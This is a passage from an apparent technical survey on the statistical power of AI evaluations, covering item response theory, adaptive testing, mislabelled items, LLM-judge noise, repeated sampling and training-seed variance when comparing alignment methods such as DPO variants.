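The two-parameter model assumes that a weak enough model always fails and a strong enough model always passes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, though, a model that knows nothing still passes about a quarter of the time. And some questions are so vague that even an excellent model often gives an answer that the key does not accept. The four-parameter model adds a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

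P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Difficulty now marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling. The information becomes

a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)² × P(1 − P))

which reduces to a²P(1 − P) when c is 0 and d is 1. The loss from even ordinary guessing is considerable. With a discrimination of 1 and perfect aim, a floor of 25% cuts an item's information from 0.25 to 0.15, and the number of items needed for a gap of 0.2 rises from 1,570 to about 2,620. Adding a ceiling of 90% raises it to about 3,630. Turning a multiple-choice question into one with a free answer can thus be worth as much as adding a thousand items, if a program can still score the answers reliably. A judge's errors have a similar effect, since an erring judge passes some bad responses and fails some good ones.

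### Graded scores and pairwise preferences

Many alignment benchmarks do not mark responses as right or wrong, so researchers have to convert the scores or extend the statistical model. The simplest conversion is a cut-off. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used one for AlpacaEval 2, where the judge's preference is a number between 0 and 1. They set the cut-off so that the overall share of passes roughly matched the average score, then fitted an ordinary pass-or-fail model.

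A cut-off discards the difference between a narrow win and a clear one. The graded response model, a standard extension of IRT, keeps that difference by treating a score from 1 to 10 as nine pass-or-fail questions: whether the response earned at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on up to 10. Each threshold has its own difficulty, so a single item can be informative over a wider range of abilities.

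For direct comparisons between two models, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers A's response to B's as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the earlier formula with a discrimination of 1 and the rival's ability in place of the item's difficulty. Comparing a model with a close rival is therefore equivalent to giving it an item whose difficulty matches its ability. When A is 0.2 units better than B, it wins 55% of comparisons, and detecting the difference takes about 785 decisive verdicts. That is half of 1,570, because each verdict compares the two models directly instead of measuring them separately.

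A benchmark with a fixed reference response, such as AlpacaEval, loses this advantage. Each model needs to answer 1,570 prompts if both are about as good as the reference, but 3,740 if both are two units stronger and beat it 88% of the time. A reference model that was well matched when the benchmark came out becomes easy to beat as models improve, and replacing it may help more than adding prompts.

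Prompts also differ in how well they reveal a difference in quality. Two competent models will give nearly the same response when asked for the capital of France, so the judge's choice between them is nearly random. Researchers can model this by adding a discrimination parameter for each prompt to the Bradley–Terry formula, which would be near zero for prompts like this one.

### Shorter benchmarks

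Early work used IRT mainly to reproduce benchmark scores from fewer items. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted an IRT model with several ability dimensions to the public results of 395 language models. They grouped items with similar parameters, kept one typical item from each group and weighted it by the group's size. They then used the fitted IRT model to predict results on the omitted items. This method estimated a language model's full MMLU score to within about 2 points on average from 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions, and it was similarly accurate with 100 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts.

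An average error of 2 points is small enough to place a new model on a leaderboard, but it is as large as many of the gaps between alignment methods. A set of items chosen to represent a whole benchmark also has to represent the items that do little to tell models apart. To separate two similar models, researchers would instead choose the items that give the most information at those models' ability levels.

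Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, running eight strong models and four weaker ones on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items in total. Their system, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate each item's four parameters. It correctly predicted 80% of held-out results, compared with 71% to 72% for traditional ways of fitting the four-parameter model.

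They then ranked the models on various sets of items and compared the results with a ranking from two sites where people vote on responses. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For the strong models, τ was only 0.24 with the full set of items. It was 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative items and 0.71 with the top 400, while 1,000 random items did no better than the full set.

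The improvement is large, but the sample is small. The reported values correspond to seven models, or 21 pairs, so the rise in τ from 0.24 to 0.90 means that the number of correctly ordered pairs rose from 13 to 20. The items were also chosen using results from these same models, and each item's four parameters were estimated from at most twelve pass-or-fail results. The finding shows that a well-chosen subset can rank models more accurately than the full set, but it is weak evidence that the same 1,000 items would rank new models equally well.

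Zhou and colleagues also found that choosing items by discrimination alone failed. The 1,000 most discriminating items achieved a τ of 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them had almost no variance. Those items mostly separated the weak models from the strong ones. This happens because an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is close to zero when every model under comparison is almost certain to pass, even if the item's discrimination, a, is large.

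Whole benchmarks show the same pattern. GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, ranked second of the eleven for average discrimination but last for average information. GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, ranked first for information despite ranking last for discrimination. Even in the harder benchmarks, many items had a difficulty of about 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. At a discrimination of 1, items that are two units too easy for a model must be 2.4 times as numerous as items that match its ability. But researchers often test new alignment methods on models with a few billion parameters, and a benchmark that is too easy for the strongest commercial systems may suit these smaller models. The rankings should therefore be checked before they are applied to smaller models.

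### Adaptive testing

Researchers who don't know a model's ability in advance can estimate it during the test and choose items accordingly. Computerised exams for people already work this way, and *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (2023) argued for testing AI models the same way.

ATLAS, the system that Li and colleagues built, shows the procedure. It needs a bank of items with known parameters, which they estimated from the results of more than 3,000 models, using a version of IRT with a guessing floor but no ceiling. The test then goes as follows:

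1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the estimate from the result. If abilities follow a standard bell curve and the item has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and no floor, a pass raises the estimate to about 0.41 and a failure lowers it to −0.41.
3. Calculate the information of every remaining item at the new estimate, and pick one at random from the best five. The random choice keeps the test from relying on the same few items for every model.
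4. Ask that item, update the estimate again and recalculate its standard error.
5. Stop when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, but not before 30 items or after 500.

With a threshold of 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items in its bank. Its estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it used 48 items and had an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items.

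These savings are smaller than they look for anyone comparing two similar models. If each model's ability estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √2 × 0.1, or about 0.4. Detecting a gap of 0.2 requires a standard error of 0.05, and therefore four times the information. Actual errors can also be larger than the standard error implies. At 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08, but ATLAS's was nearly twice that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

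Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive item selection. They fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then scored six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during pretraining. At each checkpoint, they compared plain accuracy on random items, IRT ability on random items, and IRT ability on adaptively chosen items. They judged these methods on two measures, where lower is better. The first was how much scores jumped from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall improvement. The second was how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on a different benchmark of the same skill.

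| Method | Fluctuation, 50 items | Fluctuation, 500 items | Rank error, 50 items | Rank error, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 19.1 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| IRT ability, random items | 15.7 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| IRT ability, adaptive items | 6.5 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

IRT scoring by itself improved the rankings but hardly reduced the noise, and slightly increased it with 500 items. Adaptive selection cut the noise by more than half. Scores from only ten adaptively chosen items fluctuated about as much (10.7) as accuracy on 500 random items. This fits the arithmetic above, where most of the gain in precision comes from choosing the items. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the 100-item subsets from *tinyBenchmarks*, where scores fluctuated more (30.5) than accuracy on 100 random items (19.8).

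The experiment measured progress over a whole pretraining run, during which a model goes from guessing to competence. No fixed set of items can match the model's level throughout, so adaptive testing should help most in this setting. Two finished models that differ only in their alignment method are already at similar levels, so a fixed test matched to both would capture much of the same benefit.

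The stopping rule also affects power. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The rule is reasonable for locating a single model, but comparing two neighbours at that precision would have only about 11% power. Reaching 80% would take nearly sixteen times as much information, and the number of items would have to grow by even more because the test uses the most informative ones first.

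Adaptive tests also lose some of the benefit of pairing, because two models soon receive different items. In ATLAS, tests overlapped by only 11% to 23%. To keep the paired comparison, researchers can use a short adaptive test to estimate where each model falls on the scale, then give both models the same new set of items aimed at the midpoint between the two estimates.

### Hard items and faulty items

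A search for harder items can easily turn up broken ones. If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models will consistently fail it, and it will look extremely difficult.

Land and Bikel used the ceiling of the four-parameter model to tell the two apart. They fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that an able enough model always passes, and once with it fixed at 0, so that an able enough model always fails. They flagged the 874 items, about 5% of those fitted, whose results the second version explained better. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. After they excluded merely ambiguous items from the 200 most suspicious, 95% of those remaining had a wrong label.

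GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, checked whether labels were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the check was not fully independent of the models whose disagreement had flagged the items. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items. However, the method needs a large group of models. Its precision among the top hundred items fell from 98% with the full group to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

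The share of faulty items varied widely. In the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the method flagged 32% of the items it could fit. RM-Bench was built by inserting errors into good responses, and its hard version pairs a terse correct response with a detailed flawed one. In some pairs, the detailed response is arguably still better.

An item with a wrong answer key does more damage than an uninformative one because it counts against the better model. If a share m of two-choice items have their answers reversed, the expected gap between models is multiplied by 1 − 2m while the noise stays the same. The number of items needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2m)². With 5% of answers reversed, a test needs 23% more items, and with 20% it needs 2.8 times as many.

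Selecting items by information offers some protection against mislabelled items, because items with wrong answer keys tend to have low estimated discrimination. When Hofmann and colleagues selected 100 MMLU items, the set contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection. Keeping the items that most models fail does not offer this protection.

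## Third view: take more answers and more judgments per item

On the third view, much of the noise in a comparison lies within items, because answers and judgments change from one attempt to the next, and averaging is the simplest way to reduce it. The second view's ideal item is one that the model passes half the time, but researchers learn little from a single answer to such an item. They can learn more by asking the same question again, without writing a new item.

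### Splitting the noise in two

Wang divides the variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose a model passes item i with probability pᵢ. Data variance is the variance of pᵢ across items. Prediction variance is the average across items of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within an item due to differences between the model's answers to it.

Suppose a model takes two benchmarks of 100 items each. On one, it always passes the same 50 items and always fails the other 50. On the other, it passes every item half the time. The expected score is 50% on both, and the usual standard error from a single run is 5 points on both. The first benchmark has only data noise, so a thousand repetitions would produce the same score and the same uncertainty about new items. The second has only prediction noise, so averaging ten answers per item cuts the standard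 error to 1.6 points.

The same split applies to the item-by-item difference between models A and B. If each model answers each of N items K times, the standard error of the gap is

√((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Data variance here is how much B's true advantage varies from item to item. Pairing keeps it small but doesn't reduce prediction variance, which is the sum of the two models' prediction variances because they answer independently. Averaging within each item reduces prediction variance but not data variance, so researchers gain most by combining pairing with averaging.

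Wang calculates the gap needed for significance (1.96 standard errors) on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two models each solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging several answers per problem alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, doing both lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 15 points to between 3 and 6.

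### Which kind of noise is larger

Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one answer per item, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. This is smaller than the variance of an unpaired comparison by a factor of 2, close to the median factor of 2.15 that Kotawala found on the first leaderboard. Researchers can use this formula to plan an evaluation before they have any data. At 60% accuracy and 1,000 items, the minimum detectable effect should be about 4.3 points.

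Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, data noise typically contributed less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. If it contributed exactly half as much, sampling four answers per problem instead of one would reduce the total standard error as much as using 2.5 times as many problems, and sampling unlimited answers would reduce it as much as using five times as many.

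The ratio was more extreme for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a situation much closer to a comparison of alignment methods. Wang tested them on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix 500 real software bugs, and found that data noise contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as prediction noise did. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the observed advantage of one run from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The formula above predicts about 3.6 for five answers per item. (Averaging over checkpoints also smooths out small changes in the model during training, so it is not quite the same as sampling five answers from one model.)

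Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, reduces prediction noise but can leave the total noise about the same. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, with a similar total at both. At a low temperature, each model gives nearly the same answer every time an item is repeated, so repetition no longer averages away the luck of which model happens to be right on that item. A low temperature therefore does little for a comparison with one answer per item, and it removes most of the benefit of collecting more.

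All these measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, and none covers judged preferences. Wang notes that nobody has yet shown how well they carry over to other kinds of evaluation. There is some reason to expect prediction noise to matter even more for judged preferences. Suppose the probability that B's answer beats A's averages 52% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Data variance is then 0.01, and the remaining 0.24 of the total variance comes from chance in the answers and verdicts. With 500 prompts and one pair of answers for each, the minimum detectable margin is 6.3 points. With eight fresh pairs per prompt, each judged once, it is 2.5 points. Reaching 2.5 points with one pair per prompt would take about 3,100 prompts.

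That calculation holds only if the two methods are about equally good on most prompts. If one is much better at coding and the other at creative writing, the standard deviation across prompts might be 30 points, and eight pairs per prompt would lower the detectable margin only to about 4.2 points. A small pilot with several answers per prompt can show which case applies.

The pilot needs a correction because the average of a few answers still contains some prediction noise. With K answers per item, researchers have to subtract the prediction variance divided by K from the variance of the item averages. When Wang skipped this step with five answers per item on MATH500, the estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled items. Researchers should also estimate prediction noise from the individual items. A common alternative is to run the whole benchmark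 five times and take the spread of the five scores, but this discards most of the information. In a simulated test of 100 items, its estimates had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimates.

### What an averaged score rewards

Averaging many answers per question can make a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. Suppose that A answers every question correctly 60% of the time and B 61% of the time. With one answer to each of 100 questions, the difference is undetectable. With enough answers per question, it becomes highly significant, and so would a difference a tenth of the size. Researchers still have to decide in advance how large an improvement matters.

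Averaging also favours a model that gives its best answer consistently. In Wang's example, one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90% of the time. If each answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%, provided that equivalent answers can be matched. The second model is more useful to someone who reads only one reply, even though both models can work out the same answers.

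Two models can even rank in opposite orders on their average answer and their best of many. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers and the models can keep trying, A eventually solves everything and B remains at 50%. Wang warns that post-training can have this kind of effect, raising average accuracy while making the answers less varied. Researchers comparing alignment methods should therefore say whether they measure the average reply or the best of many.

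### What random judge errors cost

A judge adds noise of its own. Let p be B's true win rate, and suppose that the judge names the wrong winner with probability e, regardless of which model deserved to win. B is then declared the winner when it deserved to win and the judge was right, or when it deserved to lose and the judge was wrong:

observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 50% + (1 − 2e)(p − 50%)

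The judge's errors therefore multiply the preference margin by (1 − 2e), which multiplies the number of items needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², as with reversed answer keys.

| Judge error rate | Observed win rate when the true rate is 55% | Increase in items | Verdicts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 1.0 times | 785 |
| 5% | 54.5% | 1.2 times | 969 |
| 14% | 53.6% | 1.9 times | 1,510 |
| 20% | 53.0% | 2.8 times | 2,180 |
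| 30% | 52.0% | 6.25 times | 4,910 |

The number of verdicts needed rises steeply as the judge's error rate approaches 50%, the rate at which it would be guessing. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% reduces the number needed by more than half, while cutting it from 5% to zero reduces it by less than a fifth.

A judge's random errors put a floor and a ceiling on the IRT response curve. If a perfect judge would pass a response with probability P, a judge with error rate e passes it with probability e + (1 − 2e)P. With an error rate of 14%, the floor is 14% and the ceiling is 86%. An item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the model's ability then loses almost half its information, so detecting an ability gap of 0.2 takes about 3,030 such items instead of 1,570.

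Judge errors do more damage on items that are too easy. For models two units above an item's difficulty, the same 14% error rate raises the number of items needed from 3,740 to about 12,000, a factor of 3.2. Good models rarely fail such items, so the few real failures are hard to find among the false ones. Choosing items, or a reference model, at the right level is therefore more important when the judge is noisy.

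In the formula, a judge's errors shrink the margin by the same amount whether they vary from one verdict to the next or recur whenever the judge sees a particular pair of responses. Adding new items helps with both kinds of error, but repeating verdicts helps only with errors that vary. Neither remedy works against judge bias, in which errors systematically favour one method.

### Two hundred prompts and a judge with 70% accuracy

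*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of alignment methods. The researchers trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 algorithms, including DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO. Searching over settings for each one took more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's specialised chips. A larger Gemma model then judged the resulting models against the fine-tuned model they started from, on 200 prompts. The researchers chose the number of prompts with a standard power calculation, and they put the judge's accuracy at 70%.

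Two hundred prompts are enough to detect an observed win rate of 60% with 80% power, which requires 196 verdicts. But if the judge were 70% accurate, its errors would shrink every margin over 50% to two-fifths of its true size, so an observed win rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of 75%. A method with a true win rate of 60% would appear to win 54% of the time, and detecting that with the same power would take about 1,230 prompts. With 200 prompts, the power would be about 20%.

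The reported win rates suggest that the judge's errors were not purely random, though. If they were, no method's expected win rate could exceed 70%, even if every one of its responses was better. GRPO won 75% on the summarisation task. DPO won 69% on both tasks, which would correspond to a true win rate of 97.5%. More likely, the judge was more accurate on some of these comparisons than on the ones behind the 70% figure, or it consistently preferred something the trained models did. The formula's 1,230 is best read as the number needed when a judge errs at random 30% of the time.

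The power calculation also covered only comparisons with the starting model, but ranking the algorithms requires comparing them with each other. GRPO led DPO by 6 points on summarisation. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the lead falls just short of significance before any correction for the number of comparisons. Testing on another thousand prompts would have added little to the work of 3,500 training runs.

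Could Spangher and colleagues have asked the judge to vote several times instead? Suppose that its errors were independent on every repeat, which is the most favourable case. Detecting a true win rate of 60% would then take the following:

| Verdicts averaged per prompt | Prompts | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| 3 | 540 | 1,620 |
| 5 | 402 | 2,010 |
| 11 | 290 | 3,190 |

Judging each answer several times reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total number of verdicts. The reduction in prompts is smaller if the judge repeats some of its errors every time.

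### How often judges change their verdicts

The gain from repetition depends on how often a judge disagrees with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. The 14% error rate in the table above comes from treating these disagreements as errors.

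The average combines 14 pairs on which only 2.9% of verdicts departed from the majority with 15 on which 23.6% did. When the calculation accounts for this difference, using one verdict per pair requires at most about 1.75 times as many items as using unlimited verdicts, rather than 1.9 times. The multiplier is lower because the judge is least consistent on pairs where it has little preference either way, and those pairs carry less information to lose.

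Yagubyan also calculated how many votes it takes to reproduce the majority verdict of all 50. One vote did so 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90% and eleven votes 95%. On the 15 unstable pairs, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. Part of this instability may not be random, because the order of the two responses varied between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first.

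These experiments used a temperature of 1. At zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Stronger judges also give inconsistent verdicts at zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) compared ten models' responses with those of an older GPT-4 reference and repeated every verdict ten times. The rates below are the chance that two verdicts on the same pair of responses differ. This measure is stricter than Yagubyan's because a single differing verdict disagrees with all the others.

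| Judge | Arena-Hard (500 prompts) | AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

A judge's verdicts change more often between runs when the models are closely matched. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, and the two were nearly even. When the run was repeated unchanged at temperature zero, 21.2% of prompts switched between win, tie and loss. The outcome changed on 43% of prompts where the judge had shown no preference in a separate run, and on about 5% of those where it had shown a strong one. Two variants of DPO are likely to resemble this case more than the mixed field that Ayyagari tested, though part of the difference between the two studies'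 rates comes from Yorke's finer scale, on which a small shift can turn a tie into a win.

The overall score varied little across three runs (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5) because changes on individual prompts largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards its rival. Using only 500 prompts can alone produce a standard error of up to about 2 points.

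Yagubyan counts every verdict that differs from the majority as an error and concludes that 13.6 such errors per hundred questions could reverse a 10-point gap. That overstates the problem, because nearly all the errors would have to favor the same side. At the observed rates, repeating the verdicts on a hundred questions would typically shift the win rate by 3 or 4 points. Eleven votes make sense when someone needs a reliable label for a particular pair, for instance as training data, but comparing two methods requires only a reliable average.

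A consistent judge can still be uninformative. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return a verdict without reasoning first and dropped some other instructions, the share of prompts whose verdict changed between runs fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The judge became more consistent partly by picking a winner less often.

### When the judge gives grades

Judges that give grades, as on MT-Bench, are also inconsistent. In Yagubyan's experiment, repeated grades for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. With one grade for each of 80 responses per model, that noise alone would make the minimum detectable effect 0.27 points. The average difference between the paired responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

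Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied the graded response model to LLM judges. Here, unlike in the second view, θ is the quality of the response being graded, and each version of the judge's instructions has its own discrimination and thresholds. They gave seven judges four versions of every set of instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They then estimated marginal reliability, the share of the variation in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between responses rather than uncertainty. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable.

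No judge was reliable on everything. On HelpSteer-2, a collection of graded assistant responses, reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 for helpfulness and from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. On one yes-or-no question, whether a line of dialogue was understandable, no judge exceeded 0.53.

When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a five-point one, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions made most judges less sensitive to trivial changes in wording but hardly improved reliability. A finer scale adds no cost per verdict, so it is worth trying before paying for repeated judgments. However, marginal reliability depends on how much the responses differ in quality, so a judge that separates good summaries from bad ones may still have trouble telling two similar models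 apart. Marginal reliability also doesn't distinguish a judge's consistent mistakes from real differences in quality.

### When new items are the better purchase

The chance f that two verdicts on the same responses differ gives a quick estimate of how much repeated judging can help. Judge noise adds at most f/2 to the variance of each verdict, which totals about 0.25 when the models are nearly even. Judge noise is therefore at most a tenth of the total variance at a disagreement rate of 5%, and at most two-fifths at 20%. The table shows how many prompts with one verdict each would be as informative as 500 prompts with repeated verdicts on the same responses.

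| Verdicts per prompt, 500 prompts | Equivalent prompts if 5% of verdicts differ | Equivalent prompts if 20% of verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 526 | 625 |
| 3 | 536 | 682 |
| 10 | 549 | 781 |
| Unlimited | 556 | 833 |

Judging 500 prompts a second time costs as much in fees as judging 500 new ones, which would bring the total to 1,000. Even at the higher rate, no number of repeat verdicts on the original 500 would help as much as adding the new prompts.

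Ayyagari's results are consistent with this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Removing the variation between the judge's runs left the number at six, and across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, doing so never made more than one additional pair distinguishable. Ayyagari attributes the remaining uncertainty to the limited number of prompts. But each model answered each prompt only once, so the remaining uncertainty also includes prediction noise, which sampling more answers per prompt might have reduced.

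Repeating judgments only on close calls reduces variance less than adding new prompts does. Gemini's verdict changed between repeats on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. If researchers knew in advance which ones, a second verdict on each would add 12.5% to the number of verdicts and lower the total variance by at most about 5%. The same number of verdicts on new prompts would lower it by 11%.

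Money is usually better spent on new answers than on judging old ones again, because new answers average out both prediction noise and judge noise. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of questions about office documents, collected three answers to each question from each model and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade each answer three times. The variance between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between gradings of the same answer. With ratios like these, judging an answer a second time is worthwhile only if producing an answer costs more than about three to six times as much as judging it. In alignment research on small models, producing an answer usually costs less than judging it, so the best plan is to judge each answer once and spend the rest of the budget on new answers.

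Even when judgments are cheap, adding more per item helps only up to a point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that one grading was reliable enough for nine of its twelve judges and that the other three needed two. Beyond that point, according to the paper, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

Choosing between more answers and more items comes down to their prices and the two kinds of noise. If a new item costs c to write, and each further round of answering and judging costs r, the cheapest number of answers per item is about

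K = √((prediction variance / data variance) × (c / r))

If prediction variance is four times data variance and an item costs ten times as much as a round of answers, K is about 6. If prompts are free, as when researchers can draw thousands from a public collection, c is zero and researchers should use each prompt only once. The case for repetition is strongest when items are scarce, as with the 164 problems in HumanEval or a set that experts wrote by hand. Researchers can then keep adding answers until prediction variance divided by K is small compared with data variance. After that, only new items will make the comparison more precise.

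## Fourth view: train each method several times

On the fourth view, more items, better items and more judging only make the comparison between two trained models more precise, when the goal is to compare training methods. With one run per method, evaluators can't tell from the scores whether a difference comes from the method or from chance in training.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning three times under each of two reward rules, then measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Under the rule that rewarded accuracy, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant when tested within its own run. A study with only one of these runs would have reported a significant effect whose direction depended on the seed.

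### The floor that items cannot lower

Suppose that models trained by the same method differ from run to run with a standard deviation of s. If researchers train each method R times and compare the averages, training luck alone gives the difference a standard error of s√(2/R). As before, 80% power takes a true gap of 2.80 standard errors:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s × √(2/R) = 3.96 × s / √R

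With an s of 1 point, one run per method cannot reliably detect a gap under about 4 points, and three runs cannot detect one under about 2.3. Both figures assume unlimited items. A real benchmark adds its own noise, so the full standard error is

√(2s²/R + σ²/N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, as in the first view. Kotawala's worked example there had a σ² of 0.327. With that value, an s of 1 point and one run per method, the two terms are equal at about 1,600 items. Beyond that, most of the noise comes from training.

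Ignoring the training term also produces false positives, and a bigger benchmark makes this worse. If two equally good methods are each trained once and the error bar is calculated from the items alone, the test finds a significant difference 15% of the time with about 1,450 items and 51% of the time with about 13,100, instead of the intended 5%. The larger benchmark is better at detecting real differences between the two trained models, but these differences come from chance variation between training runs.

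### Why few runs need a t-test

The formula for the floor treats s as known, but researchers usually estimate it from the same few runs. With only three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

The t-test allows for this by raising the gap needed for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per method and 2.78 with three. The table gives the minimum detectable effect with unlimited items when s is 1 point. For any other s, the minimum detectable effect is the table's value times s.

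| Runs per method | s known in advance | s estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 points | no test possible |
| 2 | 2.80 points | 5.65 points |
| 3 | 2.29 points | 3.07 points |
| 5 | 1.77 points | 2.02 points |
| 10 | 1.25 points | 1.32 points |

The penalty is severe with two runs and almost gone with ten. A group that trains many models with one recipe can reduce it by pooling the estimates of s across methods, but only if the methods' results vary by about the same amount from run to run.

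### Twenty loss functions, five runs each

Li's study, published in March 2026, is the most direct test of whether DPO variants differ. Of its roughly 240 training runs, 100 compare DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds per method, on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The preference data came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and each trained model was tested on the 1,319 test problems. Li compared every variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, a difference had to reach p < 0.0026 to count as significant.

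| Method | Mean accuracy | SD over 5 runs | Gap to DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by about 1 point, far less than changing the size of the model does, and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

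The result for ORPO suggests a weaker conclusion. Its lead over DPO has a standard error of √((2.27² + 0.60²)/5), or 1.05 points, so the lead is 3.9 standard errors. That would be very strong evidence if the standard deviations were known, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs, which leaves Welch's test with only about 4.6 degrees of freedom. With so few, the corrected threshold is about 6 standard errors, or 6.3 points, and ORPO's lead falls short of it. To have an 80% chance of passing, ORPO would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points.

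The study's standard deviations contradict Li's claim that five seeds give 80% power to detect a 1-point effect. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, the corrected test would detect a true 1-point gain about 1% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 80 runs per method without the correction and about 150 with it.

So the null result partly reflects low power. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. ORPO is the best of 19, so its lead is probably inflated, but the data do not show that it is negligible. Even KTO could be almost 4 points better than DPO, although their averages are close.

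### A seed that changed nothing

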